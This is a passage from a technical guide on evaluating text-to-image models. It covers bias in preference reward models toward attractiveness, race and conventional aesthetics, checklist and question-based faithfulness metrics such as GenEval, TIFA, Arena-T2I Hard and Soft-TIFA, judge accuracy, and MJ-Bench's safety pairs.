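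Besides accuracy, the paper reports F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error. Together, the two measures imply that the unattractive picture was the right answer in about nine pairs out of ten or more, so a tool that always picked the unattractive picture would have come near the top of the table. The test is reliable evidence that HPSv3 tends to score conventional pictures higher, but much weaker evidence about whether CLIP can tell a requested fault from an accidental one. BLIP's accuracy and F1 score are consistent only if the share of such pairs was quite different, so one of them may be a misprint.

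In a second, more controlled experiment, the researchers generated pictures expressing happiness and edited them to express anger, fear or sadness, trying to leave everything else unchanged. They scored both versions against a prompt that asked for the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the edited picture higher 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so 96%, 79% and 95% of the time, and ImageReward 55%, 49% and 77%. Such pairs are easy to make and for a person to check, and people request angry faces more often than deliberately blurred photographs.

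The evidence from real paintings is weaker. HPSv3 gave Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* only 1.73 on a prompt that asked for Fauvism, the style of bold, unnatural color that the painting helped to start. Ordinary pictures from Google's image generator Nano Banana averaged 12.1. But these scores come from different prompts, and the preference models were trained mostly on AI-generated pictures.

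The researchers use these results to argue against building a single standard of taste into image models. They accept that an average preference exists statistically, but they object that a system built around it serves an imaginary average person rather than the person who typed the prompt. They compare it to a machine that sorts pineapples by the flavor most people like and throws out the sour one a customer ordered. They also worry that developers may favor clean, cheerful pictures to protect their own reputation, and that satire and anti-war art would suffer.

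The best defense of a score that favors average taste is that most prompts leave a lot unspecified. Someone who types "a dog on a beach" hasn't mentioned lighting or sharpness, but will nearly always want the picture to look good. A score has to favor something when the prompt doesn't specify these qualities, and average taste is a sensible guess. People with unusual wishes can state them or use negative guidance, which steers a generator away from qualities the user lists. Guo's team found that negative guidance can work well but takes careful tuning.

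That reply justifies a default, but the people in Guo's test cases have already said what they want, and HPSv3 still scores the default higher in most pairs. This would matter to a studio that makes horror posters, because HPSv3 would score the wrong pictures higher, but a shop that generates product photographs may never send a prompt like those in the test cases.

HPSv3's results also show that a stronger network can recognize a mismatch with the prompt and still produce a score that gives more weight to looks. In Su's caption tests, HPSv3 was far better than PickScore at telling whether one object was above another. In Guo's test, it was far worse at ranking the prompt-following picture first. An evaluator therefore needs both kinds of test, since a good result on captions does not predict a good result when the better-looking picture is the less faithful one.

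### Attractive faces

Faces are convenient for the second test because a prompt can ask for one without saying how attractive it should be. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) first studied how people rank faces. The 47 participants with usable answers each ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were photographs of real people. Some participants ranked by "image fidelity/quality" and others by their "aesthetic preference". All participants then rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

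The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, which should be of similar technical quality. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether they were judging fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The link was weaker when they judged fidelity (p = 0.028) but did not disappear, which fits the larger pattern that annotators' instructions shape what a score is trained to measure. One weakness is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, and may have rated a face as more attractive because they had just ranked it first. The p-values also don't measure the size of the effect.

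To see how much this could matter in a public ranking, the researchers used the participants' choices in a simulated Elo leaderboard. One team consisted of less attractive real photographs (average attractiveness rating 34.1) and the other of more attractive AI-generated faces (67.9). Each team started at 1500 points, and the researchers ran 10,000 simulations with the comparisons in random order. The AI team finished on 1561.9 and the real photographs on 1438.1, a lead of about 124 points. On the chess scale, that corresponds to winning about 67% of votes. The lead was 117 points among participants who judged fidelity and 131 among those who judged aesthetics.

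When the researchers reversed the selection and put the more attractive faces on the real team, that team led by only 12 points. The difference in attractiveness was also smaller, at 9.8 points compared with 33.8 in the first set-up. A straight line through the two results would put the AI team about 19 points ahead if both teams were equally attractive. On that rough estimate, attractiveness accounts for about 105 points of the AI team's 124-point lead in the first set-up, and something else about the AI faces accounts for the rest. Mannering and colleagues call this a constructed scenario. It shows that a model could rank higher on a leaderboard because its faces are prettier, but it does not measure how much this has affected any existing leaderboard, and few real leaderboards consist only of faces.

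The preference models showed the same tendency. The researchers took 100 portraits and used an editing model to strengthen or weaken 40 labeled attributes, such as "attractive", "young" or "wearing a hat", one at a time. They scored the resulting 16,000 pictures against the caption "a photo of a face", which is equally true of all of them. The correlation between the strength of the "attractive" edit and the score was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. No other attribute correlated more strongly with any of these four scores. Attractiveness was not among the five strongest attributes for CLIP or the Aesthetic Score, which suggests that the pattern comes from training on votes.

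ImageReward was the exception. Its correlation with attractiveness was 0.30, and three other attributes had a stronger effect, the strongest being narrow eyes at −0.39. When the researchers replaced the fixed caption with a detailed one written by a language model, ImageReward's link with attractiveness disappeared, while for the other models it mostly weakened but remained. Mannering's team suggest that ImageReward's annotation process may be the reason, since it put less emphasis on personal taste and had annotators rate each image before ranking. That is plausible, but ImageReward also uses a different network, which may explain part of the difference.

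An edit labeled "attractive" may also change age, makeup, the sharpness of the picture or other things. The researchers therefore also tested HPSv3, which had real photographs in its training data, on two sets of unedited photographs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in both sets. The researchers also scored 50,000 new pictures from five image generators, this time against the prompts that had produced them. Across four preference models, the correlations with predicted attractiveness ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. The figures of 0.64 and 0.68 therefore apply when attractiveness is the main thing that varies. The link is weaker in an ordinary batch of portraits, but it is still present in most cases.

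The scores' preference for attractive faces matters for faithfulness mainly if it persists when the prompt asks for something else. The researchers tested this with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". They raised the HPSv2.1 score using ReNO, a method that repeatedly adjusts the random noise a generator starts from to increase a chosen score. With the generator PixArt-α, the average HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 over 20 steps, while the average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pictures followed the prompt at the start, and the score rose as they stopped following it. With SDXL-Turbo, predicted attractiveness rose less, from 0.49 to 0.69.

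The attractiveness figures come from another model, which matched human labels on 81% of its validation photographs. The figures are therefore rough, but a rise from 0.15 to 0.87 is too large for that model's errors to explain.

Mannering's team tried two remedies. One was the wording of the instructions, where asking about fidelity helped somewhat. The other adjusts the scores afterward. If S is the original score and A the predicted attractiveness of the face, the adjusted score is

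Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

The researchers chose β₀ and β₁ to keep Ŝ close to S while reducing the mutual information between Ŝ and A, a measure of how much knowing one reveals about the other. They fitted the two values on 1,000 pictures per generator and tested them on the other 9,000. For HPSv3 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all the combinations they tried, the final correlation was between −0.01 and 0.11.

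The adjustment takes little compute and works as intended, but it does not make a preference score a measure of faithfulness, because it removes one unwanted influence without adding any information about the prompt. It would also be wrong to apply it when the prompt asks for an attractive face, and it depends on a model of attractiveness that has its own biases. The researchers consider the finding about instructions more durable.

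Like attractiveness, a person's race and gender can affect the scores even when the prompt doesn't mention them. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored matched sets of pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPSv2 and ImageReward generally ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest. This held even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest", so an association between White faces and good qualities does not fully explain the ranking. When the prompt named an occupation, scores tended to be higher for pictures of the gender that mostly does that job.

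ImageReward's mild result on attractiveness therefore does not show that it is neutral about faces in general. Switching to a question-based metric does not solve the problem either, since VQAScore ranked White people highest for positive prompts and much lower for negative ones. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that the matched pictures also differed in small ways, such as earrings or background, but the same ordering appeared in several datasets. An evaluator who tests with faces should vary race, gender and age as well as attractiveness.

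### Richly detailed images

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, report that adding attractive detail to a picture often lowers its preference score, though it should raise the score if only appeal counted. They trace this to CLIP and BLIP, the networks behind the older preference models. These networks learned to match pictures with their captions, and a picture full of things its caption doesn't mention matches it less closely.

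The paper expresses the idea in terms of information. Let I(t) be the information in the text, I(v) the information in the image, and I(v; t) the information they share. CLIP's score then behaves roughly like

I(v; t) / √(I(t) · I(v))

Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information. A plain image contains those 4 and 5 others, so I(v) is 9 and the score is 4/√36, or 0.67. A richer image contains the same 4 and 12 others, so I(v) is 16 and the score is 4/√64, or 0.50. Both images show everything in the prompt, but the richer one scores lower. CLIP doesn't calculate these quantities, so the formula is more useful for explaining this tendency than for predicting its size.

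To measure the effect, Ba and colleagues took 800 short prompts and had language models expand them with details of style and setting. Six image generators made pictures from both versions. For all six, the pictures from the expanded prompts had lower average scores on CLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore, but a higher average Aesthetic Score.

The drops were mostly small. PickScore's average fell by between 0.02 and 0.29 points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size means the plainer picture would win between 50.5% and 57% of votes. Some of the drop may be justified, because a generator can lose part of the original request when the prompt adds mist, ornaments and golden light. The older Stable Diffusion 1.5, which presumably handles long prompts worst, had the largest drop on PickScore and ImageReward.

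Ba's team proposed a new score to fix the problem. Their Image-Contained-Text (ICT) score measures how much of the prompt an image contains and is meant to ignore whatever else is there. For ordinary images, the training target is

min(CLIP(I, P) / θ, 1)

where I is the image, P the prompt and θ a threshold. If θ were 0.30, images with CLIP scores of 0.30 and 0.36 would both get 1, and one with 0.24 would get 0.8. Once an image has passed the threshold, a closer match to the text earns nothing more. The researchers gave a target of 1 to every image made from an expanded prompt, then trained CLIP to reproduce the targets. A second model, the HP score, judges the image without the prompt, and the two can be multiplied together.

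The headline results for these scores are less impressive than they look. The researchers built sets of three images: a rejected and a chosen image from Pick-a-Pic's votes, and a new one that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made from an expanded prompt. They assumed the new image was the best. ICT scored it above the voters' choice 100% of the time, but ICT was trained on data labeled under the same assumption and may simply have been detecting images from the newer generator. On the pairs that people had voted on, ICT agreed with the voters 64.7% of the time and PickScore 74.8%.

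The same test weakens the claim that preference models generally give detailed images lower scores. PickScore scored the new, detailed image higher than the voters' choice in 75.4% of cases and HPSv2 did so in 71.6%, compared with 58.0% for ImageReward and 52.8% for CLIP. The new images came from a much better generator, so the test does not isolate the effect of detail, but it suggests that the penalty for detail is small enough for other improvements to outweigh it.

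Ba's approach treats extra content as harmless as long as the requested content is present. That suits a prompt like "a castle at night", which leaves room for a moon and some trees, but not "a single green triangle, minimalist", where anything else in the picture is a mistake. Ba's team show examples in which their model handles such prompts well. Still, an evaluator should decide beforehand whether unrequested objects count against an image's faithfulness, and give annotators the same rule.

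On these images the Aesthetic Score rose while PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward fell, so the preference scores must still reflect some of the text matching they inherited. Even a small drop is hard to explain if they reward only appeal. The evidence better fits a mixture of text matching and learned taste, in proportions that differ from model to model. HPSv3 appears to weight taste heavily, and ImageReward less so.

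Subtracting an aesthetics score from a preference score therefore does not give a reliable measure of faithfulness. The subtraction might help with attractive faces, but with richly detailed images it would lower a score that is already too low. A useful test set needs pairs in which the better-looking image omits something the prompt asks for, and also pairs in which both images include everything the prompt asks for and differ only in the amount of harmless detail. A measure of faithfulness should give both images in the second kind of pair about the same score.

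## Measure faithfulness with questions drawn from the prompt

Preference scores mix faithfulness with taste, so an evaluator who wants to measure faithfulness alone needs another method. The usual one is to split the prompt into single requirements and check the image for each. If the prompt is "two red cups to the left of a blue bottle", an image with two red cups and no bottle should lose points for the missing bottle.

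### Detectors, questions and probabilities

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) checks images with an object detector, a network that finds objects of known types and draws a box around each one. Its 553 prompts, written from templates, cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counts, colors, positions, and two objects in different colors. The detector learned 80 types of object from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. It normally reports an object at a confidence of 0.3, but the threshold is 0.9 for counting tasks because it tends to report too many objects when several of one type appear together. The software compares the centers of the boxes to check positions. To check a color, it crops the object, paints the background gray and has CLIP choose among the color names.

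An image passes GenEval only if it matches everything in the prompt. No GenEval prompt combines a count, two colors and a position, but the same steps applied to the cups example would fail the image and report a missing bottle.

This worked well on images from 2023. On 1,200 images, GenEval's judgments matched those of human annotators about 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIPScore matched them 80% of the time when its pass mark was tuned separately for each task. Ghosh and colleagues already knew of some hard cases, including objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same type, and clip art.

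TIFA, also from 2023, uses questions instead of a detector. A language model reads the prompt and writes questions with expected answers, such as "How many cups are there?" and "two". A visual question answering model, which answers questions about pictures, then looks at the image. The score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones:

TIFA = (1/N) Σ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ]

Here N is the number of questions, aᵢ is the expected answer to question i, and âᵢ is the model's answer. The term 1[âᵢ = aᵢ] is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. Questions can cover things a detector has no category for, such as an art style.

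TIFA treats every question separately, which is a problem when an object is missing. "Is the bottle blue?" has no sensible answer for a picture without a bottle, but the model has to answer anyway and may output yes. Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) records which questions depend on others, so the bottle's color counts only if there is a bottle. DPG-Bench applies the same idea to 1,065 longer prompts of about 70 words each.

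VQAScore, from 2024, puts the whole prompt into one question:

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this image show [prompt]?")

A vision-language model assigns a probability to each possible next word of its reply, and VQAScore is the probability of "Yes". This preserves the model's uncertainty, since a doubtful case can get 0.5. But a score of 0.3 for the cups could mean that the bottle was missing, the cups were the wrong color or the model had misunderstood the prompt.

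### The Arena-T2I Hard checklist

Ban and colleagues built Arena-T2I Hard, released in June 2026, from requests that people had typed on Arena's website between January and March. They filtered out unsafe prompts, personal information and submissions that were not requests for a new image. From the rest, they picked 310 very long prompts that produced many questions. The average prompt has about 430 words and 30 questions. One prompt, which describes a portrait down to a tattoo's wording and two pupils in each eye, produces 74 questions.

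The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, splits the prompt into yes/no questions, each about one visible requirement. Ban's team instructed it to cover every important detail and to ask nothing about things the prompt neither mentions nor implies.
2. For each question, the model lists the parents, which are the questions that need a "yes" first. A question about an object's color depends on the object's existence. A question about the relation between two objects depends on the existence of both.
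3. The software starts with the questions that have no parents and works outward through those that depend on them.
4. If any parent has failed, the question fails automatically. Otherwise the answer comes from a vision-language judge, which can reply "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". "Irrelevant" counts as "no".
5. The score is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of questions.

The table applies this to the cups. It assumes that the cups' position on the left side of the picture leads the judge to wrongly answer yes when asked only about the relation.

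| Question | Parents | Judge's answer if asked | With dependencies | Flat checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there cups? | none | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Are there exactly two cups? | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Are the cups red? | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Is there a bottle? | none | no | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Is the bottle blue? | 4 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Are the cups to the left of the bottle? | 1 and 4 | yes | 0 | 1 |
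| Score | | | 3/6 | 4/6 |

The output loses three of the six points for the missing bottle because three questions concern it. It would have lost more if the prompt had also described the bottle's label, cap and contents. The penalty for a missing object therefore depends on how much detail the prompt gives about it, which may differ from how much the user cares about it.

Dependencies also make some of the judge's mistakes lower the score more. If the picture is perfect but the judge overlooks the bottle, a flat checklist gives 5/6 and the dependent one 3/6. Ban and colleagues give a real example, an image of the Hindu god Vishnu sitting under a sacred tree. When Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions one at a time, it found the tree and also accepted its green leaves and the sunlight coming through it. When it answered them all at once, it rejected the tree, so the leaves, the sunlight and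 the detail of the bark all failed automatically.

### How accurate the judge and the questions are

To test possible judges, Ban's team took 100 real prompts, made one image for each with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and had a person answer all 1,810 questions. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate judge, at 93.0%. Qwen3.5-27B reached 91.9%, and the team made it the default because it is easier to run at training scale. The published comparison of 11 image generators used Gemini 3 Flash.

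These figures are less impressive given that the person answered "yes" 1,268 times and "no" 505 times, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have been right on about 72% of those questions. Specificity, the share of real failures a judge catches, is a more useful measure. The two better judges had a specificity between 0.81 and 0.85, so they accepted roughly one failed requirement in six. The weaker Qwen3-VL-32B had a specificity of 0.49 and accepted about half.

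A lenient judge raises every score and also makes generators look more alike. If a generator meets a share p of the requirements, the judge will report on average

p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

where sensitivity is the share of satisfied requirements that the judge accepts. Qwen3-VL-32B had a sensitivity of 0.99. Without dependencies, it would give about 85% to a generator that truly meets 70% of requirements and 94% to one that meets 90%. A real gap of 20 points would shrink to less than 10.

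The test has two weaknesses. Only one person labeled the answers, so we can't tell how often a second person would have disagreed. The images also came from a much older generator than the ones used in the published comparison, and the judges may do better or worse on images from those newer generators.

The questions could also introduce error. Ban and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-5.4, split the prompts into questions again, and the same judge rescored the 11 generators on the 243 prompts where both sets of questions worked. Scores fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but the two sets of averages correlated at 0.991 and no generator moved more than one place in the ranking. GPT-5.4 wrote about 43 questions per prompt. The paper gives about 10 for Gemini 3 Pro in this comparison and about 30 everywhere else, so one of those figures is probably wrong.

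On individual prompts, the generators' results under the two sets of questions agreed much less, with an average correlation of 0.67. The choice of language model evidently matters little for ranking generators over hundreds of prompts, but it matters a good deal for judging which of two pictures follows one prompt better. Anyone making that judgment should read the questions.

### Benchmarks that image models outgrow

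Easy prompts don't distinguish between generators when nearly all of them succeed. The 11 generators that Ban and colleagues compared scored between 0.89 and 0.97 on DPG-Bench and between 0.84 and 0.95 on DSG's prompts, but between 0.52 and 0.86 on Arena-T2I Hard. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 are about one point apart on DPG-Bench (0.970 and 0.959) and 13 points apart on Arena-T2I Hard (0.855 and 0.722). Near the top of DPG-Bench, a one-point difference could easily come from the judge.

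A benchmark can also become inaccurate even if its prompts and software stay the same. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human judgments of images that eight generators made from the original GenEval prompts. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, GenEval's score was within three points of the human score. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GenEval's score was 75.4%, which was 17.7 points below the human score of 93.1%. GenEval also ranked Gemini below both Qwen-Image and Bagel, whereas people rated it about level with Qwen-Image and clearly ahead of Bagel.

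GenEval's detector was trained on COCO photographs, which newer models' images do not always resemble. In COCO, a dining table usually appears from above or with chairs or people around it. Kamath and colleagues show a table generated by Bagel that the detector labeled a bench. Even a perfect detector would not make GenEval useful for current models, because Gemini's images already scored 96.7% with human raters when a language model expanded the prompts first.

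Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) found more signs of the same problem when they tested EPIC, a system that checks an image against each requirement in the prompt, then edits or regenerates it if something is wrong. GenEval failed 227 of EPIC's images, but GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of those satisfied the prompt. The failure counts imply about 2,200 images in all. If GPT-5.5 was always right and GenEval's passes were all correct, the true failure rate would be under 2% instead of about 10%. But GPT-5.5 may have been too lenient, and it did not review the images that GenEval passed. The audit is good reason to distrust a GenEval failure on a recent image, but it can't give the detector's overall error rate.

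Kamath's team replaced GenEval's prompts with 800 harder ones, also made from templates. Each has between 3 and 10 "atoms", which are objects, attributes, counts and relations. The cups prompt has six. On a sample that people labeled, Qwen-Image with expanded prompts did best, getting 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. The second figure is lower because one wrong atom makes the whole prompt wrong. If each atom has an 85.3% chance of being right, independently of the others, a six-atom prompt comes out entirely right about 39% of the time. The whole-prompt figure is more useful to someone who has to redo an image after any mistake.

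GenEval 2 also comes with a new score, Soft-TIFA, which uses one question per atom and records the probability of the right answer, much as VQAScore does. Suppose the judge gives the right answers about the cups' presence, number and color a probability of 0.95 each, those about the bottle's presence and color 0.05 each, and the one about the relation 0.30. The ordinary average, 0.54, estimates the share of atoms that are right. The geometric mean, the sixth root of the product of the six probabilities, is only 0.29 because the very low values pull it down sharply. Kamath and colleagues use the geometric mean as an estimate for the whole prompt.

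The geometric mean separated correct from incorrect images slightly better than the alternatives, with an AUROC of 94.5%, against 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA with the same vision-language model. However, it overestimated the share of prompts that each of the eight generators got entirely right. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6%, while people judged 31.0% of its images correct. The score ranked the generators mostly correctly, so it is better for comparing them than for estimating their success rates.

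Vision-language judges can become outdated too. The researchers ran VQAScore with three judges released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each judge's scores agreed well with human ratings on images from generators older than the judge, and less well on images from newer ones. Agreement fell less with Soft-TIFA, perhaps because judges can more easily answer a question about one atom when the kind of image is unfamiliar. The smaller drop is encouraging, but the test covered only about a year of releases.

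### Requirements that the questions miss

An image loses no points for failing a requirement that no question covers. Mun and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare prompts with the lists of requirements that EPIC had extracted from them. The lists were complete for 781 of the 800 GenEval 2 prompts, but for only 147 of 200 prompts from DrawBench, an older set with less regular wording. The DrawBench lists mostly missed requirements about pose, style, overall composition and who does what to whom. When GPT-5.6 Sol also did the extraction, 82% of the DrawBench lists were complete. That figure may be slightly too high, because a model checking its own lists may overlook the same requirements it missed when writing them.

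Checklist questions need careful wording when a prompt rules something out. For "an empty street with no cars", a checklist that counts "yes" answers should ask "Is the street free of cars?" If the language model writes "Is there a car?" instead, an image with cars scores higher than one without. Detector errors are also harder to notice, because an image passes when the detector misses a car. EPIC treats an exclusion as satisfied when its confidence that the forbidden object is present is below 0.35. Mun's team checked 1,000 of EPIC's decisions, of which only two concerned exclusions. EPIC got both right, but two cases are too few to show how well the method works.

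Requirements that the prompt doesn't state are even harder to check. A picture with two red cups, a blue bottle and a large green dog would score 6/6 on the example checklist, and so would one in which the cups had partly melted into the table. Few people would accept either picture, but the prompt doesn't mention dogs or the shape of a cup. One remedy is to add a fixed question about unrequested objects and report the result separately from the main score. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a paper on training image models, similarly uses the same four yes/no questions for every image to detect styles nobody asked for.

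Another remedy is to take some of the questions from the image. In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) trained two small vision-language models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, to generate their own questions and answer them. For alignment, the questions come mainly from the prompt. For image quality, the model first lists the objects and relations it detects in the image, using the prompt as context, and then generates questions about whether each looks realistic and well formed. These questions should lower the score for the melted cups. Each answer gets a score from 1 to 5, and an evaluator can keep the alignment and image-quality scores separate.

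Marjit and colleagues report that, across 11 benchmarks, DynEval's scores match human judgments better overall than those of earlier evaluators. Its training used no human ratings. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, wrote and answered the questions for 250,000 examples, and DynEval's small models learned to imitate it. The small models need little compute to run, but they have probably learned some of the larger model's mistakes. Anyone using DynEval should save the questions it writes, because the same model chooses what to check and grades the result.

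### Where frontier image models stand

The best image models now handle short, plain requests almost perfectly but do less well on long ones. Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) met about 86% of the requirements in Arena-T2I Hard, the highest share of the 11 generators. It failed about 17 of the 74 questions on the portrait, including those about the double pupils and the exact text of the tattoo. Scores varied most on prompts that depend on written text, from 0.47 to 0.91. Ban and colleagues also found that a high place in Arena's ranking did not guarantee a high score.

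*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, October 2026) aims to find what the strongest models still can't draw. Its 801 prompts contain requirements that are strict but easy to state, such as 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131, or a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun. Each image must first pass easy questions, such as whether there are many dice and whether their top faces are visible. An image that fails any of these scores zero. The rest are checked against the hard questions, about two per prompt. The strict score is the percentage of prompts for which the image passes every hard question, and the relaxed score gives partial credit.

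Vision-language judges are poor at counting 23 dice at a glance. For most prompts, the software first marks the evidence on the image, such as a box around each die or a line extending the compass needle. The judge checks whether each mark is in the right place, and the software tries again if not. An ordinary program then counts the boxes or tests whether the line meets the sun. On 117 hard questions, this raised agreement with people from 68.4% to 91.5%. Across a larger set of 365 questions, each answered by three people, agreement was 95.3%.

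The table gives some of the results. GPT-4.1 rated how attractive the images were on a scale from 0 to 10.

| System | Aesthetic rating | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 4.61 | 40.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, drawing with code | 4.61 | 37.5 | 52.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 5.08 | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 4.62 | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 5.51 | 14.9 | 29.6 |

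The most faithful systems in the table are general language models that write a program to draw the picture. GPT-Image-2.5 made the most attractive images but had the lowest strict score of the five. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for it, its strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. The largest gain, from 6.5 to 55.8, came on prompts that imply a result without stating it, so GPT-Image-2.5 can evidently draw many of these pictures once another model has worked out what should be in them. The rewriting did not help with spatial prompts, where the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5.

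OpenAI's image models have improved with each release, from a strict score of 5.2 for GPT-Image-1 to 14.9 for GPT-Image-2.5. Hu, Bell and Zheng chose the prompts for their difficulty, so these scores do not describe ordinary use. The scores also exclude images on which the software could not mark the evidence reliably. Weaker generators produced more of these images, many of which would probably have failed, so the real gap between weak and strong models may be wider than the gap in scores.

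### Choosing prompts, a judge and a human-labeled sample

The main set of prompts should come from the people who will use the generator. A random sample of their requests gives an estimate of everyday performance, which Arena-T2I Hard cannot do because Ban's team selected long and complicated prompts. It helps to add a smaller set that targets known weaknesses, such as counting, exclusions and written text, and to report its results separately. Template prompts are easy to check, but progress on them may not carry over to other prompts. EPIC raised its generator's whole-prompt score on GenEval 2 from 34% to 71%, but human comparisons of DrawBench images made with and without EPIC showed no significant difference in how well the images matched their prompts.

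Many image services expand a prompt before generating the image. The evaluator should test the service as people will use it, report whether expansion was on, and always write the questions from the original prompt. In Kamath's study, expansion raised the human score of the generator FLUX.1-dev on the old GenEval prompts from 73.1% to 95.3%.

Scores also vary by chance because a generator produces a different image each time. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* puts this noise at about 1.3 points for one generator and 2.4 for another with one image per prompt, and about half that with four. A two-point lead from single images may therefore be due to chance. More images per prompt do not make up for having few prompts, however. With 300 prompts and a pass rate near 50%, the choice of prompts alone gives a standard error of almost three points.

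A suitable judge is at least as recent as the generators it scores and can be run again later in the same version. Kamath and colleagues recommend open models because companies change or withdraw closed ones. The judge's accuracy should be broken down by type of requirement. Mun's team found that EPIC's checker, which combines detectors with other tools, recognized 85% of satisfied requirements for visible text and 76% for exact counts, but only 37% for actions. Such a checker would underrate a generator whose users mostly ask for people and animals doing things.

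Evaluators need labels on a sample of their own images, even when published accuracy figures are available. The sample should include every generator in the comparison, and answers the judge accepted as well as those it rejected. Estimating a specificity of about 0.85 to within five percentage points takes roughly 200 real failures. If 28% of requirements fail, as in Ban's test, the evaluator needs to label about 700 answers, and somewhat more in practice because answers about the same image tend to be right or wrong together.

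Kamath's team asked annotators separately whether an image matched the prompt and whether it was well made, so that one judgment wouldn't influence the other. Three people labeled each of the old GenEval images, and the team took the majority answer. Annotators should also read the full prompt before they see the checklist, and note anything the checklist leaves out and anything in the image that nobody asked for.

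## Test whether the score notices unsafe images

In the basic test, the evaluator scores pairs of images, one safe and one unsafe, against the same instruction and counts how often the safe image scores higher. If the two images are equally attractive and fit the instruction equally well, a score unaffected by safety will be higher for the safe image about half the time. A rate well above 50% suggests that the score is sensitive to harm, while a rate well below 50% means that something else about the unsafe images raises their scores, and the evaluator has to find out what.

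*MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) ran this test on the older preference models and on the vision-language judges of the time. The judges are long out of date, but people still use the preference models.

### How MJ-Bench made its pairs

MJ-Bench has four parts: alignment, image quality, safety and bias. In most of the benchmark, each item consists of an instruction, a better image and a worse one.

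The 724 alignment pairs come from the human votes used to build PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward. A vision-language model selected pairs in which the rejected image had a given kind of error, such as a wrong color or count, and the chosen image did not. People then checked the selection. Because the more faithful image is always the one the voter preferred, a score can do well on this part just by predicting votes.

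For image quality, the researchers blurred or distorted good images. To distort an image, they masked a face, limb or object and had an inpainting model, which fills in masked areas, redraw it badly. The bias part varies the age, race or gender of a person shown in an occupation or field of study. No version is better than another, so a fair scorer should give them all about the same score.

The safety part has two kinds of pairs, which the researchers made in different ways:

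- For toxicity (crime, shocking scenes and disgusting scenes), they started from prompts known to produce inappropriate images. A language model removed the one or two most harmful words from each prompt. The image generator SDXL, with its safety filter disabled, then made one image from the original prompt and one from the cleaned prompt.
- For nudity, they collected about 2,000 explicit images. Software located the exposed areas, and an inpainting model covered them, usually with clothing. The covered image is the safe one. A language model wrote the caption that served as the instruction.

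People checked the final pairs of both kinds. There are 472 nudity pairs and about 100 toxicity pairs (the paper's own counts differ slightly), so the overall safety figure mostly reflects nudity.

### Accuracy with and without ties

The first three columns of figures leave out ties. The last counts every tie as an error.

| Scorer | Alignment | Image quality | Safety | Safety, ties as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
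| CLIPScore | 59.5% | 68.4% | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Aesthetic Score | 52.7% | 92.5% | 53.6% | 27.0% |
| PickScore | 64.6% | 89.6% | 42.2% | 37.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 70.1% | 93.5% | 41.3% | 18.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.7% | 81.8% | 38.7% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 35.3% |

All three preference models did worse than chance on safety, by more than sampling error can explain. GPT-4o's 100% looks like a perfect result, but it covers only the pairs on which GPT-4o expressed a preference. The two safety figures are related by

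accuracy with ties as errors = accuracy without ties × share of pairs decided

so GPT-4o decided only about 35% of the pairs. It got all of those right and called the other 65% a tie. PickScore decided 88%. It scored the safe image higher in 37% of all pairs and the unsafe image higher in 51%. For ImageReward those shares were 25% and 39%, and for HPSv2.1 19% and 27%.

Either figure alone would mislead. GPT-4o rated the two images equal in most pairs, so leaving out ties makes it seem able to sort any images by safety. Counting ties as errors makes it look slightly worse than PickScore, although PickScore favored the unsafe image in half the pairs and GPT-4o never did. A third figure is more useful for someone who has to show one image from each pair. If a coin toss settles the ties, GPT-4o would pick the safe image about 68% of the time and PickScore about 43%.

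In MJ-Bench's code, ties also depend on a threshold that the user chooses. Two images tie unless their scores differ by more than this threshold. Raising it produces more ties, and because scoring models have different ranges, the same threshold can be stricter for one model than for another.

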